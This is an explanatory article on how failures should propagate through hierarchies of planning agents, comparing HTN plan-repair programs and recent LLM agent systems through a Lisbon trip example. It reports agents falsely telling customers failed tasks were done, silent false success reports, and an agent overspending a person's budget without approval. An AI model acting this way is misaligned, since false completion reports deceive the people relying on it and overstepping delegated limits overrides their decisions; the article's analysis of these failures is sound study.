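# How failures should propagate through hierarchies of planning agents

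## Task hierarchies and the ways they fail

Hierarchical planning solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller tasks, and splitting those again, until each piece is an action that a machine or a person can carry out directly. Artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that plan this way since the 1970s. Builders of AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, have since adopted the same structure. An orchestrator splits a job and hands the parts to other agents, and workers at the bottom of the hierarchy do the searching, booking or coding.

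Eventually, part of a task will fail. The agent responsible for it can try to fix the problem alone or pass it to the level above. If it passes up every small obstacle, the hierarchy is pointless, but if it fixes everything itself, it may break a limit that matters at a higher level.

The most exact account of this choice comes from hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, in which a planner breaks tasks down using recipes that people wrote in advance. In *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, Georgievski and Aiello (2014) date the idea to NOAH, a planner from 1975. The early work was mostly practical. In *HTN Planning*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) analysed how hard such problems are to solve and noted that very little theory had come before. SHOP, a fast planner from 1999, began a family of programs that plan-repair researchers still use.

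### Tasks, methods and the decomposition tree

An HTN planner works with two kinds of task. A primitive task, or action, is one that can be executed, such as booking a seat. It has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the changes it makes. In Georgievski and Aiello's notation, a state *s* is a set of facts, and applying an action *o* to it produces the state (*s* \ eff⁻(*o*)) ∪ eff⁺(*o*). The planner removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true.

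A compound task, such as "travel to Lisbon", cannot be executed directly. The planner needs a method, which is a stored recipe for breaking the task into subtasks. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, represent a method as a name, the task it serves, the preconditions under which the planner may use it, and a sequence of subtasks. One task may have several methods. The planner picks one whose preconditions hold, replaces the task with its subtasks, and repeats this until only a sequence of actions remains, which is the plan.

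The decomposition tree records how the planner derived its plan. In the version used in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), each compound task has below it the method chosen for it, each method has below it its subtasks, and the actions are the leaves. Unlike a bare list of actions, the tree shows what each action is for, so when one fails, the planner can trace upward to the method that called for it and the task that method served.

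In standard HTN planning, a compound task is only a name. *HDDL* (2019), which defines a common language for describing such problems, gives compound tasks no preconditions or effects of their own, though several related formalisms do. An agent therefore completes "travel to Lisbon" by completing the subtasks of some method for it, and nothing in the formalism separately checks that anybody is in Lisbon. Whoever writes the method must ensure that its subtasks achieve this. Georgievski and Aiello recount that the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP because its hand-written knowledge was faulty and it produced plans that did not solve the problems.

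### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose a person asks a trip planner, which is an AI agent, to get five people to a 09:00 meeting in Lisbon for at most 6,000 euros, with no overnight flights. The trip planner delegates to a transport agent, a lodging agent and a meeting agent, and the transport agent uses a booking worker to deal with the airlines. Written as an HTN decomposition tree, the plan might look like this:

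```
get five people to the 09:00 meeting          task
  method: arrive the day before
    travel to Lisbon                          task
      method: one flight for the whole group
        find a flight                         action
        book five seats                       action
        take the flight                       action
    stay the night                            task
      method: one hotel
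        reserve five rooms                    action
    arrange the meeting                       task
      method: use the client's office
        confirm the room and the time         action
```

Two days before departure the airline cancels the flight. What should happen next depends on what else is available and on who may change what:

- **Case A.** Another flight fits every limit. The transport agent can have the worker book it.
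- **Case B.** The only remaining flight lands at 11:00 on the day of the meeting. The trip would still work if the meeting moved, but only the trip planner can move it.
- **Case C.** Every option breaks the budget or the rule against overnight flights. Only the person can relax either one.

From where the booking worker sits, the three cases start with the same cancellation notice.

### What counts as a failure

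*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose the booking worker misreads the date in its instructions. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong date in its notes is the error. If the worker rereads the instructions and corrects the date before booking, no failure follows. Many errors never affect the service a system delivers. But if the worker books five seats for the wrong day, it has failed the transport agent, and that failure becomes a fault at the next level up. The definitions also cover partial failures, such as booking only four of the five seats, and failures caused by a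 bad specification, such as one that doesn't say the five must arrive together.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule to language-model agents. They examined 142 failed runs, divided each job into subtasks following the HTN pattern, and took the first unsuccessful subtask as the failure, since later mistakes may result from it. They did not count mistakes that the agent corrected without harming the outcome. In an airline job, they split "modify the reservation" into judging whether the rules allow the change and making it, because the two go wrong for different reasons.

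Failures differ in what the agent knows about them. Zaidins and colleagues call a state anomalous if it differs from the one the plan predicted. In the mildest case, the rest of the plan still works, as when the airline moves the flight to another gate or the seats cost 40 euros less than expected. Such an anomaly is not a failure, and an agent that reports every one of them up the hierarchy only adds noise.

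An anomaly becomes a predicted failure when some later step will no longer be possible. The Lisbon cancellation is a predicted failure because nobody has gone to the airport yet. Zaidins and colleagues distinguish two strengths of prediction, using pre(*a*) for the preconditions of an action *a* and pre\*(*a*) for the set that also includes the preconditions of every method that begins with *a*. If pre(*a*) will not hold, the action cannot run. If pre(*a*) will hold but pre\*(*a*) will not, the action can run, but the method that called for it no longer applies. For example, the method "one flight for the whole group" might require a reserve of 500 euros when a rise in the hotel price has cut the reserve to 300. The worker could still find and book the seats, and a program that checks only the preconditions of actions would let it do so.

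An action fails when the agent attempts it and does not get the expected result, for instance when an airline's site rejects a payment. To detect this, the agent needs a record of what it expected. Rizzo and colleagues attach expected effects to each action and have a monitor compare them with the observed state. The monitor stores any preconditions that did not hold, effects that did not appear, or deadlines that passed, and later steps use this information to choose a response.

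A planner that proves a task impossible and one that runs out of time both return no plan, so the two failures are easy to confuse. Zaidins and colleagues tested three repair programs on simulated planetary rovers, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. Rewrite left 99 problems unrepaired; it proved that 97 of them had no repair and timed out on the other 2. IPyHOPPER left 97 unrepaired, 78 of them because of timeouts, and SHOPFixer left 35, with 3 timeouts. (The paper's table of success rates implies somewhat fewer failures for IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer, but not enough to change the comparison.) If the level above the planner receives only "no repair found", it cannot tell that more time might solve many of IPyHOPPER's remaining problems but would be wasted on nearly all of Rewrite's.

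Even a proof of impossibility holds only under the rules of the search that produced it. All three programs faced identical plans and disturbances, so SHOPFixer must have repaired at least 62 of the problems that Rewrite had proved impossible. The two results are compatible because Rewrite defines repair more strictly. Similarly, "there is no flight" may mean that no flight exists, that none exists within the limits the transport agent was given, or that the worker stopped looking after ten minutes. Song and colleagues put the last case in its own category, for agents that use up their allowance of turns or text before finishing.

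The last kind is silent failure, in which the level above receives no signal and treats the subtask as successful. The worker reports five seats booked, but the airline has no record of them, and the lodging agent goes on to pay for rooms. A failure can also be silent without a false report. In a simulated sea rescue that Rizzo and colleagues describe, waves can wash rescued people off a boat, and the agent steering it detects the loss only when it delivers its passengers and the count is short.

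Language-model agents often fail without reporting it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined customer-service runs by eight model families from around the turn of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of 393 failures in airline tasks, 45% ended with the agent telling the customer that the job was done. The figure was 3% of 442 failures in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. Advani cautions that one domain with such checks is not enough to show that they caused the difference, and a message to a customer is not quite the same as a report to an orchestrator. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were classed as silent semantic errors, in which the run finished with a wrong answer, often without any hard error signal.

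### Repairing, escalating, replanning and giving up

An agent that knows about a failure can respond in four broad ways. Local repair means changing only the part of the plan under the agent that met the failure. In case A, the transport agent swaps one flight for another, and the hotel and the meeting stay the same. Escalation means passing the failure, and the decision about it, to the next level up or to a person, with a failure report that explains what went wrong. Cases B and C both call for escalation, and in case C the trip planner has to escalate in turn. Replanning means making a new plan for the whole remaining task without having to keep the old one. For example, the trip planner might drop the flight, the hotel and the client's office and arrange a video call instead, if the person accepts one. Abandonment means ending work on a task without achieving it.

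Whether a change counts as local repair or replanning depends on the level of the hierarchy. If the transport agent discards its arrangements and starts again with trains, that is still local repair to the trip planner, because no other branch has changed. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) uses similar terms differently, distinguishing "global replanning", which discards the plan, from "local adjustment", which continues from the last subgoal that succeeded. This distinction is based on how much of the plan the agent keeps, not on authority.

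Abandoning a goal also needs care. Rizzo and colleagues give each goal a condition under which it counts as unachievable, and their agent drops the goal if that condition holds. Deferring a goal instead leaves it in a stack so that the agent can resume it later. If their agent finds no plan at all, it stays idle until the situation changes. Waiting may be sensible for a lone vehicle, but in a hierarchy an idle worker can look much like a busy one, and a worker that gives up without reporting it produces a silent failure. In case C, the transport agent would be wrong to abandon the trip on its own judgement, since a task that is impossible under the person's limits may become possible if the person changes one.

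### From one plan tree to many agents

In classical HTN planning, the whole tree belongs to one program. Its levels are levels of description, and when a failure moves up the tree, the program just works on a larger part of its own plan. In the Lisbon example, each level is a separate agent with its own instructions, view of the world and permissions. The two structures look alike on paper, and *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) deliberately combines them. A planner keeps a task network, while a separate orchestrator for each leaf task directs workers. Each result comes back marked resolved or open. If the network cannot settle the question, the planner builds a new one from the top, keeping the evidence already found. In a sample of 200 web-research questions, it did so for 35 and got 27 of those right. Switching off the rebuilding lowered accuracy from 92.0% to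 89.5%, a difference of five questions.

The tree carries over, but some of what HTN researchers learned about trees carries over less well, starting with anything that relies on methods. Deng and colleagues' planner has no library of methods; a language model invents each decomposition during the run. An HTN planner with a finite set of options under a task can establish that none of them works, so it has a principled point at which to move up the tree. An agent that can always think of something else to try never reaches that point, so the rule "exhaust the options below before going higher" gives it no place to stop. When such an agent reports that a task is impossible, it has nearly always just timed out.

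With invented recipes, finished subtasks are also weaker evidence that the whole task is finished. *Dittany* (2026), a framework for repairing multi-agent systems, describes runs in which several agents complete their assigned work but their combined outputs leave part of the request unmet. For example, the flight, hotel and meeting room can all be booked with nobody assigned to get five people from the airport to the office. Hand-written methods can have the same gap, as SHOP's disqualification showed, but an engineer who finds it can fix the recipe once for every later plan. Deng and colleagues have each new decomposition checked for coverage of its parent task. More structure in the plan may also help. Aghzal and colleagues tested small models from 2025 on 104 web tasks. In plain-language plans, 70.6% of the steps matched a step in a human plan, compared with 84.6% when the model wrote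 in a formal planning language. After a round of replanning, though, the formal plans omitted 14.5% of the human steps, up from 2.2%.

Reports are another weak point. The repair programs that Zaidins and colleagues compared receive the current state as an input and assume it is correct. A trip planner relies on messages instead, and if the booking worker's message is false, the planner will look for the damage in the wrong branch or not look at all, however careful its method for finding the smallest broken part of the tree. Honest reports can also be given too little weight. Deng and colleagues count a task as completed whether its result is resolved or open, so a later task that depends on it starts with whatever evidence there is. That is reasonable for research, where half an answer is often useful. It would be a poor rule for the lodging agent, which should not pay for rooms while the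 question about the flight is still open.

Unlike a branch of a plan tree, an agent may also have reasons to keep quiet about a problem. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in rank or experience wide enough to stop junior crew from voicing concerns. They suggest that AI agents, which tend to agree with whoever instructs them, may be similarly reluctant to challenge or reject a request. They propose a framework and do not test this claim. Aghzal and colleagues make a compatible recommendation based on their failure data. They would give the executing agent an explicit way to signal uncertainty or ask for a new plan, so that it does not have to force a concrete action at every step.

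The deepest difference is authority. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation is more than decomposition, because the delegator hands over responsibility and some power to act along with the subtask. That power usually shrinks at each level down. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a scheme for authorising AI agents, describes scoped delegation, in which the delegate receives only a subset of the delegator's permissions and may pass some of those to another agent. The person can change the budget, the trip planner can move the meeting but not change the budget, and the transport agent can do neither.

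A single HTN planner has no such internal borders. In case B it would move up from the flight to the trip, find a method that begins by rescheduling the meeting, and use it. In case C it would report that no plan exists, unless the domain's author had let methods change the budget, in which case it might change it. HTN research on repair favours the smallest change that makes the plan work again. Among agents, the smallest change may be one that the agent has no right to make. For example, paying 200 euros over the limit disturbs the Lisbon plan far less than moving a meeting. An agent that minimises disruption without regard to permission will sometimes choose to overspend, which changes the person's limit without their approval. This is one form of goal drift.

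## Local repair in hierarchical planners

When an action fails, a planner can use the decomposition tree to find the task the action was serving, then try to fix that task and leave the rest of the plan alone. The programs IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer work this way. A third program, Rewrite, ignores the old tree and builds a new plan that includes the actions already carried out. For the same failure, one program may find a repair where another finds none, because they use different definitions of "repair".

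### One cancelled flight, three programs

A smaller version of the Lisbon plan is enough to show how each program works:

```
get the group to Lisbon                         task
  method: arrive the day before
    travel to Lisbon                            task
      method: fly together
        a   find a flight                       action
        b   book five seats                     action
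        c   take the flight                     action
    stay the night                              task
      method: hotel by the office               (needs arrival by 22:00)
        d   check in                            action
```

The planner's library holds one alternative for each of the two lower tasks. "Go by rail" consists of *a'* (find a train), *b'* (book five seats on it) and *c'* (take the train). "Hotel by the station" has one action, *e* (check in there), and no condition on arrival time. The office-hotel method has its 22:00 condition so that nobody reaches the meeting short of sleep. Checking in needs only free rooms and a staffed desk. The airline cancels the flight after the worker has done *a* and *b*, and the only train arrives at 22:30.

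IPyHOPPER, which Zaidins, Roberts and Nau introduced in *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair*, begins with the task directly above the failed action. It removes the decomposition of "travel to Lisbon" and looks for another one that works from the current state. Going by rail does. If every method had failed, the program would have climbed to "get the group to Lisbon" and tried again there. It then simulates the rest of the plan, action by action. An action that cannot run counts as a new failure, and the program repairs the task above it in the same way. If that task has no repair, the program goes back to its previous repair and tries a different one. In this case the simulation reaches *d*, finds rooms free and the desk staffed, and ends. Including the work already done, the sequence is *a*, *b*, *a'*, *b'*, *c'*, *d*. The 22:00 condition plays no part, because IPyHOPPER checks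 a method's conditions only when it is choosing that method. (*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), which adapts IPyHOPPER to travel itineraries, notes that reusing a plan like this does not guarantee the fewest edits.)

SHOPFixer does more work in advance. It records causal links while it makes the original plan, as Goldman, Kuter and Freedman explain in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*. A causal link is a triple ⟨*e*, *p*, *t*⟩, in which action *e* made the fact *p* true and task *t* relies on it. The Lisbon plan contains the link ⟨*b*, five valid seats, *c*⟩. When the cancellation makes "five valid seats" false, SHOPFixer looks up the earliest task that relied on it and finds *c*. A task can break because the conditions of its method no longer hold. If a method and its first action both break, SHOPFixer starts with the method, since the action was in the plan only because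 the method applied.

SHOPFixer then jumps back to the point in its saved search where it chose how to travel. This backjumping skips decisions that had nothing to do with the failure, whereas ordinary backtracking would first undo the latest decision, the hotel. SHOPFixer treats *a*, *b* and the cancellation as fixed, picks the train, and then plans the night again, because it loses the old expansions of any tasks to the right of the one it repairs. Goldman and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it helps here because the office-hotel method no longer applies with arrival at 22:30. SHOPFixer chooses the station hotel instead, and the sequence is *a*, *b*, *a'*, *b'*, *c'*, *e*. SHOPFixer may also repair a task that would have worked anyway, because a task that needs either of two facts gets a link to only one of them.

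Rewrite, introduced by Höller, Bercher and colleagues in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation*, turns the broken plan into a new planning problem that an ordinary HTN planner can solve, so it needs no repair procedure of its own. The new problem begins in the original state, before anyone looked for a flight, with an added marker fact *l*₀. A copy of *a* requires *l*₀ and replaces it with *l*₁. A copy of *b* requires *l*₁, replaces it with *l*₂, and includes the cancellation in its effects. Every ordinary action and the goal require *l*₂, so a solution has to begin with the two copies. Wherever a method calls for *a* or *b*, the planner may use the copy instead.

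For the Lisbon plan, this new problem has no solution, because no combination of methods in the library yields *a*, *b*, *a'*, *b'*, *c'*. "Fly together" is the only method that produces *a* and *b*, and it then requires *c*, which is impossible. Rewrite therefore reports that the plan cannot be repaired. The disagreement between the three programs depends on when the disturbance comes. If a flood had closed the office hotel after the group landed, all three would have chosen the station hotel, because the actions already carried out would have formed a complete "travel to Lisbon".

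### What counts as a repair

Rewrite's strictness has a purpose, even though its answer looks perverse here. Höller and colleagues describe a car that pays a toll for each road segment it uses in a city centre, with all the payments due on the way out. The methods enforce this by adding one payment for every segment. The car sets out on a route with three toll segments, and after the first one the driver finds the next road closed. A planner that starts again from the car's position finds a new route with three more toll segments and three payments, so the car uses four segments but pays for only three. Rewrite has to account for the segment already driven, so its plan includes four payments.

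Some local repairs would also handle the toll correctly. If IPyHOPPER replaces only the remaining part of the journey, the payment owed for the first segment remains higher in the tree. But if the method "fly together" had ended with "claim back any unused fares", replacing the whole method with a train journey would have removed the claim.

A satellite example from the 2025 comparison by Zaidins and colleagues shows the drawback of the strict rule. A satellite switches on an instrument, calibrates it against a ground station and turns towards its target, but the instrument loses its calibration before the satellite can take the picture. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer treat the preparation as having failed and add a second calibration. Rewrite proves that no repair exists, because the methods in this domain always put an observation after a calibration and so never produce a plan with two calibrations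 in a row.

The three definitions can be stated compactly:

- For Rewrite, a repair is a complete plan for the original task, valid from the original starting state, whose first actions are exactly those already executed.
- For SHOPFixer, a repair replaces the decomposition of one or more tasks above the failures until pre\*(*a*) holds for every remaining action *a* when its turn comes.
- For IPyHOPPER, a repair does the same, but only pre(*a*) has to hold.

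Since pre\*(*a*) contains everything in pre(*a*), any plan that passes SHOPFixer's test also passes IPyHOPPER's. Zaidins and colleagues prove that SHOPFixer's solutions are a subset of IPyHOPPER's, and often a proper subset. (One sentence in the published proof reverses the inclusion, but the theorem and the rest of the argument are clear.) Only IPyHOPPER accepts the plan that ends at the office hotel at 22:30.

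Rewrite finds some of the same solutions as SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, and some that neither can find. Suppose the library had a method "fly, with the airline's coach as a fallback", which applies only while flights are on sale. Its steps are to find a flight, book five seats and take the coach. Rewrite can reinterpret *a* and *b* as the first two steps of that method, because flights were on sale when the worker began. The other programs would have to start the method from the current state, in which it no longer applies. Zaidins and colleagues also show that SHOPFixer can find any repair that both Rewrite and IPyHOPPER can find.

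### The 2025 comparison

The theorems describe idealised versions of IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer that can take any option at each choice. Real programs search in some order and can run out of time. Zaidins and colleagues tested all three programs in three standard domains: satellites taking pictures, rovers collecting data and sending it to a lander, and Openstacks, in which a factory fills orders for combinations of products. They ran 50 batches per domain. Each batch attempted every problem once, with one random disturbance, such as a power loss, a lost sample or a failed shipment, at a random point in the plan. The 300-second limit applied in every domain.

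| | IPyHOPPER | SHOPFixer | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, 1,000 runs | 100% repaired | 100% | 60–85%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers, 1,000 runs | 92.5% | 97.3% | 90.2% |
| Openstacks, 1,500 runs | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Rovers failures, main text | 97, of which 78 timeouts | 35, of which 3 timeouts | 99, of which 2 timeouts |
| Rovers failures, supplement | 75, of which 18 proved unsolvable | 27, of which 14 proved | 98, of which 91 proved |

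The main text and the supplement give different Rovers counts, and the percentages follow the supplement. Both show the same pattern for Rewrite and IPyHOPPER, but SHOPFixer left 13 failures without a proof according to the supplement and 3 according to the main text.

IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on small problems, although it runs in interpreted Python and SHOPFixer in compiled Lisp. It keeps no dependency records, so it has little to set up. It undoes one decision at a time, which made it fail more often on harder problems. It repaired 36% of the disturbances in the last Rovers problem and between 72% and 78% in the last three Openstacks problems. SHOPFixer repaired all of these, even though IPyHOPPER has a larger set of permissible solutions.

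Rewrite's perfect score on Openstacks shows that its strictness need not hurt its performance much. The researchers had added an action that resets an order, so that the disturbances would not create dead ends. In Openstacks, what happens next depends more on preconditions than on the methods, so a planner can fit a new plan around almost any set of completed actions. Rewrite has trouble where the methods prescribe a fixed sequence, as they do for calibration.

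The team behind the comparison included developers of both SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, but it had to write its own version of Rewrite because no runnable one was available. Zaidins and colleagues advise taking the results on Rewrite's speed "with a large grain of salt". This caveat matters less for Rewrite's failures, because few of them were timeouts.

### No repair, or no time

On the last Rovers problem, IPyHOPPER failed on 32 of the 50 disturbances without proving any of them unsolvable. Rewrite proved that 9 had no repair, but SHOPFixer repaired all 50.

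More time or a better search might have solved IPyHOPPER's 32 cases, and neither requires a higher level to make a decision about the goal or its limits. Repairing Rewrite's 9 cases requires a looser rule that lets the program abandon a half-finished task and start it again. Whether that is acceptable depends on the commitments already made, such as an unpaid toll or a non-refundable fare, and possibly only a higher level has that information.

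A planner can finish its search and still wrongly report that no repair exists. On the third Rovers problem, the supplement lists 18 of the 50 cases as proved unsolvable by IPyHOPPER, yet SHOPFixer repaired all but 14 of the 50. Since every SHOPFixer repair is also a legitimate IPyHOPPER repair, at least four of those proofs must be wrong. IPyHOPPER's search missed valid repairs, perhaps because it used a simpler way of finding routes between waypoints.

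Better engineering also cannot remove timeouts altogether. Höller and colleagues point out that finding an HTN solution that begins with a given sequence of actions is undecidable in general, so no program is guaranteed to reach an answer on every problem. A useful failure report would therefore include whether the search finished, which limits and definition of repair it used, and how far up the tree it went. If the transport agent reports that no option exists under 6,000 euros, the trip planner can ask about the budget, but if the agent reports that it stopped after checking two airlines, the planner should probably tell it to check a third.

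### How earlier programs protected the rest of the plan

Fixing one task can damage another. Kambhampati and Hendler addressed this in 1992 with validation graphs, which record why each part of a plan should work. They used the graphs to find and patch the parts that a change had disrupted. Höller and colleagues note that this method handled changes to the starting state or the goal and was not built around failures during execution.

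Ayan, Kuter and colleagues added execution in *HOTRiDE* (2007). When an action fails, HOTRiDE climbs to the highest task that failed with it, the one whose parent has not failed, and re-decomposes that task. It then checks whether any later task has lost a condition it relied on and, if so, tries to re-decompose that task too. If it cannot, it tries other repairs for the original failure, and it moves up to the parent only when those run out. In simulated evacuations with an optimal plan of 12 actions, HOTRiDE always reached the goal in 12, while replanning with SHOP generally took more. SHOP reached the goals as often as HOTRiDE once the researchers had written extra methods to track completed work, which is feasible in a small domain.

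IPyHOP, IPyHOPPER's predecessor, is more cautious. It keeps the completed part of the tree and replans everything after the failure. In *HTN Replanning from the Middle*, Bansod, Patra and colleagues (2022) justify this by arguing that repairing only the task above a failure may be wrong, because a much later action may depend on something the failed action was supposed to produce. In a simulated disaster rescue, IPyHOP failed on 29 of 961 solvable problems, compared with 493 for a planner that started from the top each time.

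IPyHOPPER keeps the later branches and uses simulation to find those that no longer work. In tests against IPyHOP on Openstacks, Rovers and Satellite problems, this reduced computing time by 34% to 41%. On a course for underwater robots, however, IPyHOPPER had higher plan costs than IPyHOP on every problem. Zaidins, Roberts and Nau did not expect this and suggest it may be because most tasks on that course are optional.

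### Language-model systems that repair one subtask

Several recent systems apply the same idea to plans written by language models. SAGE, a planner for household robots by Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), asks a model to split a job into two to five sub-goals and write a block of steps for each. A set of rules, about 250 lines of ordinary code, checks that every step's preconditions hold. When a step fails, SAGE runs the completed steps through these rules to work out the current state, then asks the model to rewrite the rest of the block that contains the failure. If the new steps break a rule, the model gets one chance to correct them. SAGE then reattaches the later blocks unchanged.

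Bui and colleagues injected one failure into each task. Every method they compared recovered every time, so the methods differed only in how much computation they used. SAGE needed an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned everything that remained. Without its repair component, SAGE recovered from none of the injected failures. They also tested the rule checker, which checks preconditions, on 305 tasks from an independent benchmark. Turning it on reduced redundant steps by 2.7 to 7.4 percentage points. It raised the share of plans that could be executed by 3.6 or 3.7 points for the two smallest models and lowered it by 1.5 points for a larger one. It did not change how often plans achieved the goal, which a plan can fail to do even if every step can be executed. All the models were fairly small and open-weight, with 3 to 32 billion parameters in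 the main experiments, so the numbers may not transfer to the strongest current systems.

Task-Decoupled Planning, from *Beyond Entangled Planning* by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), also restricts what the model sees. A supervisor divides the job into a graph of subtasks. The model working on one subtask receives its description, the results it depends on and its own history, but nothing about parallel branches. If something goes wrong, it replans only that subtask. After each batch of subtasks, a separate step called Self-Revision checks whether the results still fit the graph, and can add subtasks and rewrite or remove unfinished ones.

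On multi-step research questions, Task-Decoupled Planning produced about 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act, which revises its whole plan. It also answered more questions correctly (73% against 57% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 69% against 48% with GPT-4o). Li and colleagues compare complete systems and do not test theirs with only local replanning turned off, so some of the reduction in tokens may come from the shorter context.

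The results are less encouraging on TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks. Its requirements, such as a total budget, tie the subtasks together. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Task-Decoupled Planning met 32.5% of the hard constraints, more than twice as many as any other method, but only one of its 120 plans satisfied every requirement. With GPT-4o, none of its plans did, compared with three for Plan-and-Act. Every method had so few complete successes that the difference means little, but local repair did not reliably make the parts of a plan fit together.

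### A repair that breaks the next task

Suppose the train reaches Lisbon at 00:30 and the desk at the office hotel closes at midnight. Going by rail is still a valid way to complete "travel to Lisbon", which only requires that five people get there, but the group now has nowhere to sleep.

The classical programs detect this before anyone boards the train. IPyHOPPER's simulation fails at *d*, so it moves to "stay the night" and chooses the station hotel. SHOPFixer reaches the same hotel because it replans the night anyway. If the station hotel is full, IPyHOPPER returns to "travel to Lisbon" to look for another way there, and moves further up the tree if it finds none. HOTRiDE would also look for another hotel first, then another journey, before going to the parent task.

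This works because the programs have a reliable model of what each action does. Even then, Zaidins, Roberts and Nau caution that IPyHOPPER's plans are guaranteed correct only under conditions that nobody has yet defined well. They also suspect that the subtasks in their test domains were only loosely connected, which would make local repair look safer than it is.

SAGE would handle the case less well. Its repair routine checks the new steps in the broken block but does not run the later blocks again before reattaching them. If its rules covered the desk's closing time, the checker would catch the problem only when "check in" came up for execution, with the group already outside the hotel.

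Li and colleagues illustrate Task-Decoupled Planning with a five-day trip to two Illinois cities on a budget of $1,900. The transport agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned day, so it looks for other transport within its own subtask. It leaves the other subtasks unchanged, including the accommodation search, which can run in parallel. They present this as a success because the failure did not spread. But a bus that leaves a day later would require another night's accommodation and more of the budget. Self-Revision could catch the conflict after the batch finishes, which is soon enough if the agents are only searching but may be too late if they are paying for bookings.

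When several steps fail, *Atomic Task Graph*, a system by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), finds the smallest earlier task that all of them came from. It then repairs the affected part of the graph, including later steps that used its output. The repaired part must take the same inputs as before and produce compatible outputs. This protects the hotel booking if the output of "travel to Lisbon" includes an arrival time, but the late train would still be an acceptable repair if the output is just "five people in Lisbon".

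A more direct solution is to work out what the rest of the plan needs before choosing the repair. Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this for two-armed robots in *LOGIV*. Their program starts with the final goal as its set of requirements *R* and works backwards through the actions to be kept. For each action *a*, it replaces *R* with (*R* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*), removing what the action supplies and adding what it needs. If an action would destroy something still in *R*, the actions cannot all be kept. The final *R* becomes the goal of the repair. In the Lisbon case, keeping *d* puts "arrive before midnight" into *R*, which rules out the 00:30 train. After the repair, the program checks the plan through to the end, and if a kept action still fails, it can replace that action and those that depend on it.

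Lu and colleagues tested how much these dependencies help by disturbing tasks partway through. The robots completed 60% of the disturbed tasks with the dependency checks and 48% without them. When the program replanned all the remaining actions instead of repairing locally, the number of valid actions it needlessly repeated rose from 0.2 to 1.6. Both results favour local repair that accounts for later tasks, but Lu and colleagues do not guarantee that their program finds the smallest repair, or any repair.

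A hierarchy of separate agents makes this harder, because the transport agent may not know when the hotel desk closes. The trip planner could pass the deadline down with the task, if it knows the deadline matters. Otherwise the transport agent has to report the new arrival time even though its own repair succeeded, so that the trip planner can check it against the desk's closing time. If the transport agent reported only "travel rebooked", the lodging agent would keep working from the old arrival time.

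## How much of a broken plan to keep

Plan stability is the amount of an old plan that survives in the revised one. It matters because other people and agents may already have acted on the old plan. By the time the airline cancels the Lisbon flight, a hotel is holding five rooms and the client has cleared the morning. A revision that moves everything may still get the group to its meeting, but somebody has to replace those arrangements.

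Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued in *Plan stability* that planners should treat keeping a revised plan close to the original as a goal in its own right. They measure the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them (notation from Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023, *Plan Commitment*). A smaller distance means a more stable revision.

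Stability is useful only if the repaired plan still works, as the two repairs of the small Lisbon plan show. IPyHOPPER dropped one action, taking the flight, and added three for the train, so its plan is at distance 4. SHOPFixer also swapped one hotel for another, which brings its distance to 6. IPyHOPPER's plan is more stable, but it sends the group to the office hotel at 22:30, after the latest arrival time that the method allowed.

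### Whether repair saves work

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that fixing a plan is not guaranteed to take less effort than making a new one. They compared two problems in ordinary, non-hierarchical planning. In the planning problem, a program must decide whether any plan reaches the goal. In the repair problem, it also receives a number *k* and an old plan made for a different starting state or goal, and it must decide whether some plan reaches the new goal while keeping at least *k* steps of the old one.

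If *k*, the number of old steps to keep, is zero, repair is the same as planning, so any method that was always fast at repair would also be always fast at planning. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Repair can even be harder than planning. Nebel and Koehler found restricted kinds of planning problem that a program can always solve quickly, but for which it is NP-complete to decide whether a plan can keep *k* old steps in their old order, so no known method is always fast. This remains true when the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. Keeping old steps adds difficulty because a planner starting afresh can accept any route to Lisbon, while a conservative one has to find the route that saves the most bookings.

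These results describe the worst case, and Nebel and Koehler expected reuse to save time in some situations. Fox and colleagues found that it could. They compared replanning from scratch with a repair program built on LPG, a local-search planner. Repair produced plans closer to the originals and could do so more efficiently. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, quotes their figures for a delivery problem with drivers and trucks. Repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. Tewari also cites their finding that repair's advantage grew with problem size.

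Nebel and Koehler distinguished between reusing an old plan to save computing time and reusing it to respect earlier commitments. If the aim is to save time, the planner should keep whatever speeds up planning. A longer search can be justified when the aim is to respect commitments, if it lets the planner keep more steps. They concluded that keeping as much of the plan as possible makes sense only if there is a downside to not carrying out steps that were already planned.

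### Seven hundred disrupted itineraries

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, published in September 2026, measures success and stability together. The researchers took accepted travel itineraries, made one or more flights, hotels or attractions unavailable, and gave the same cases to three kinds of program:

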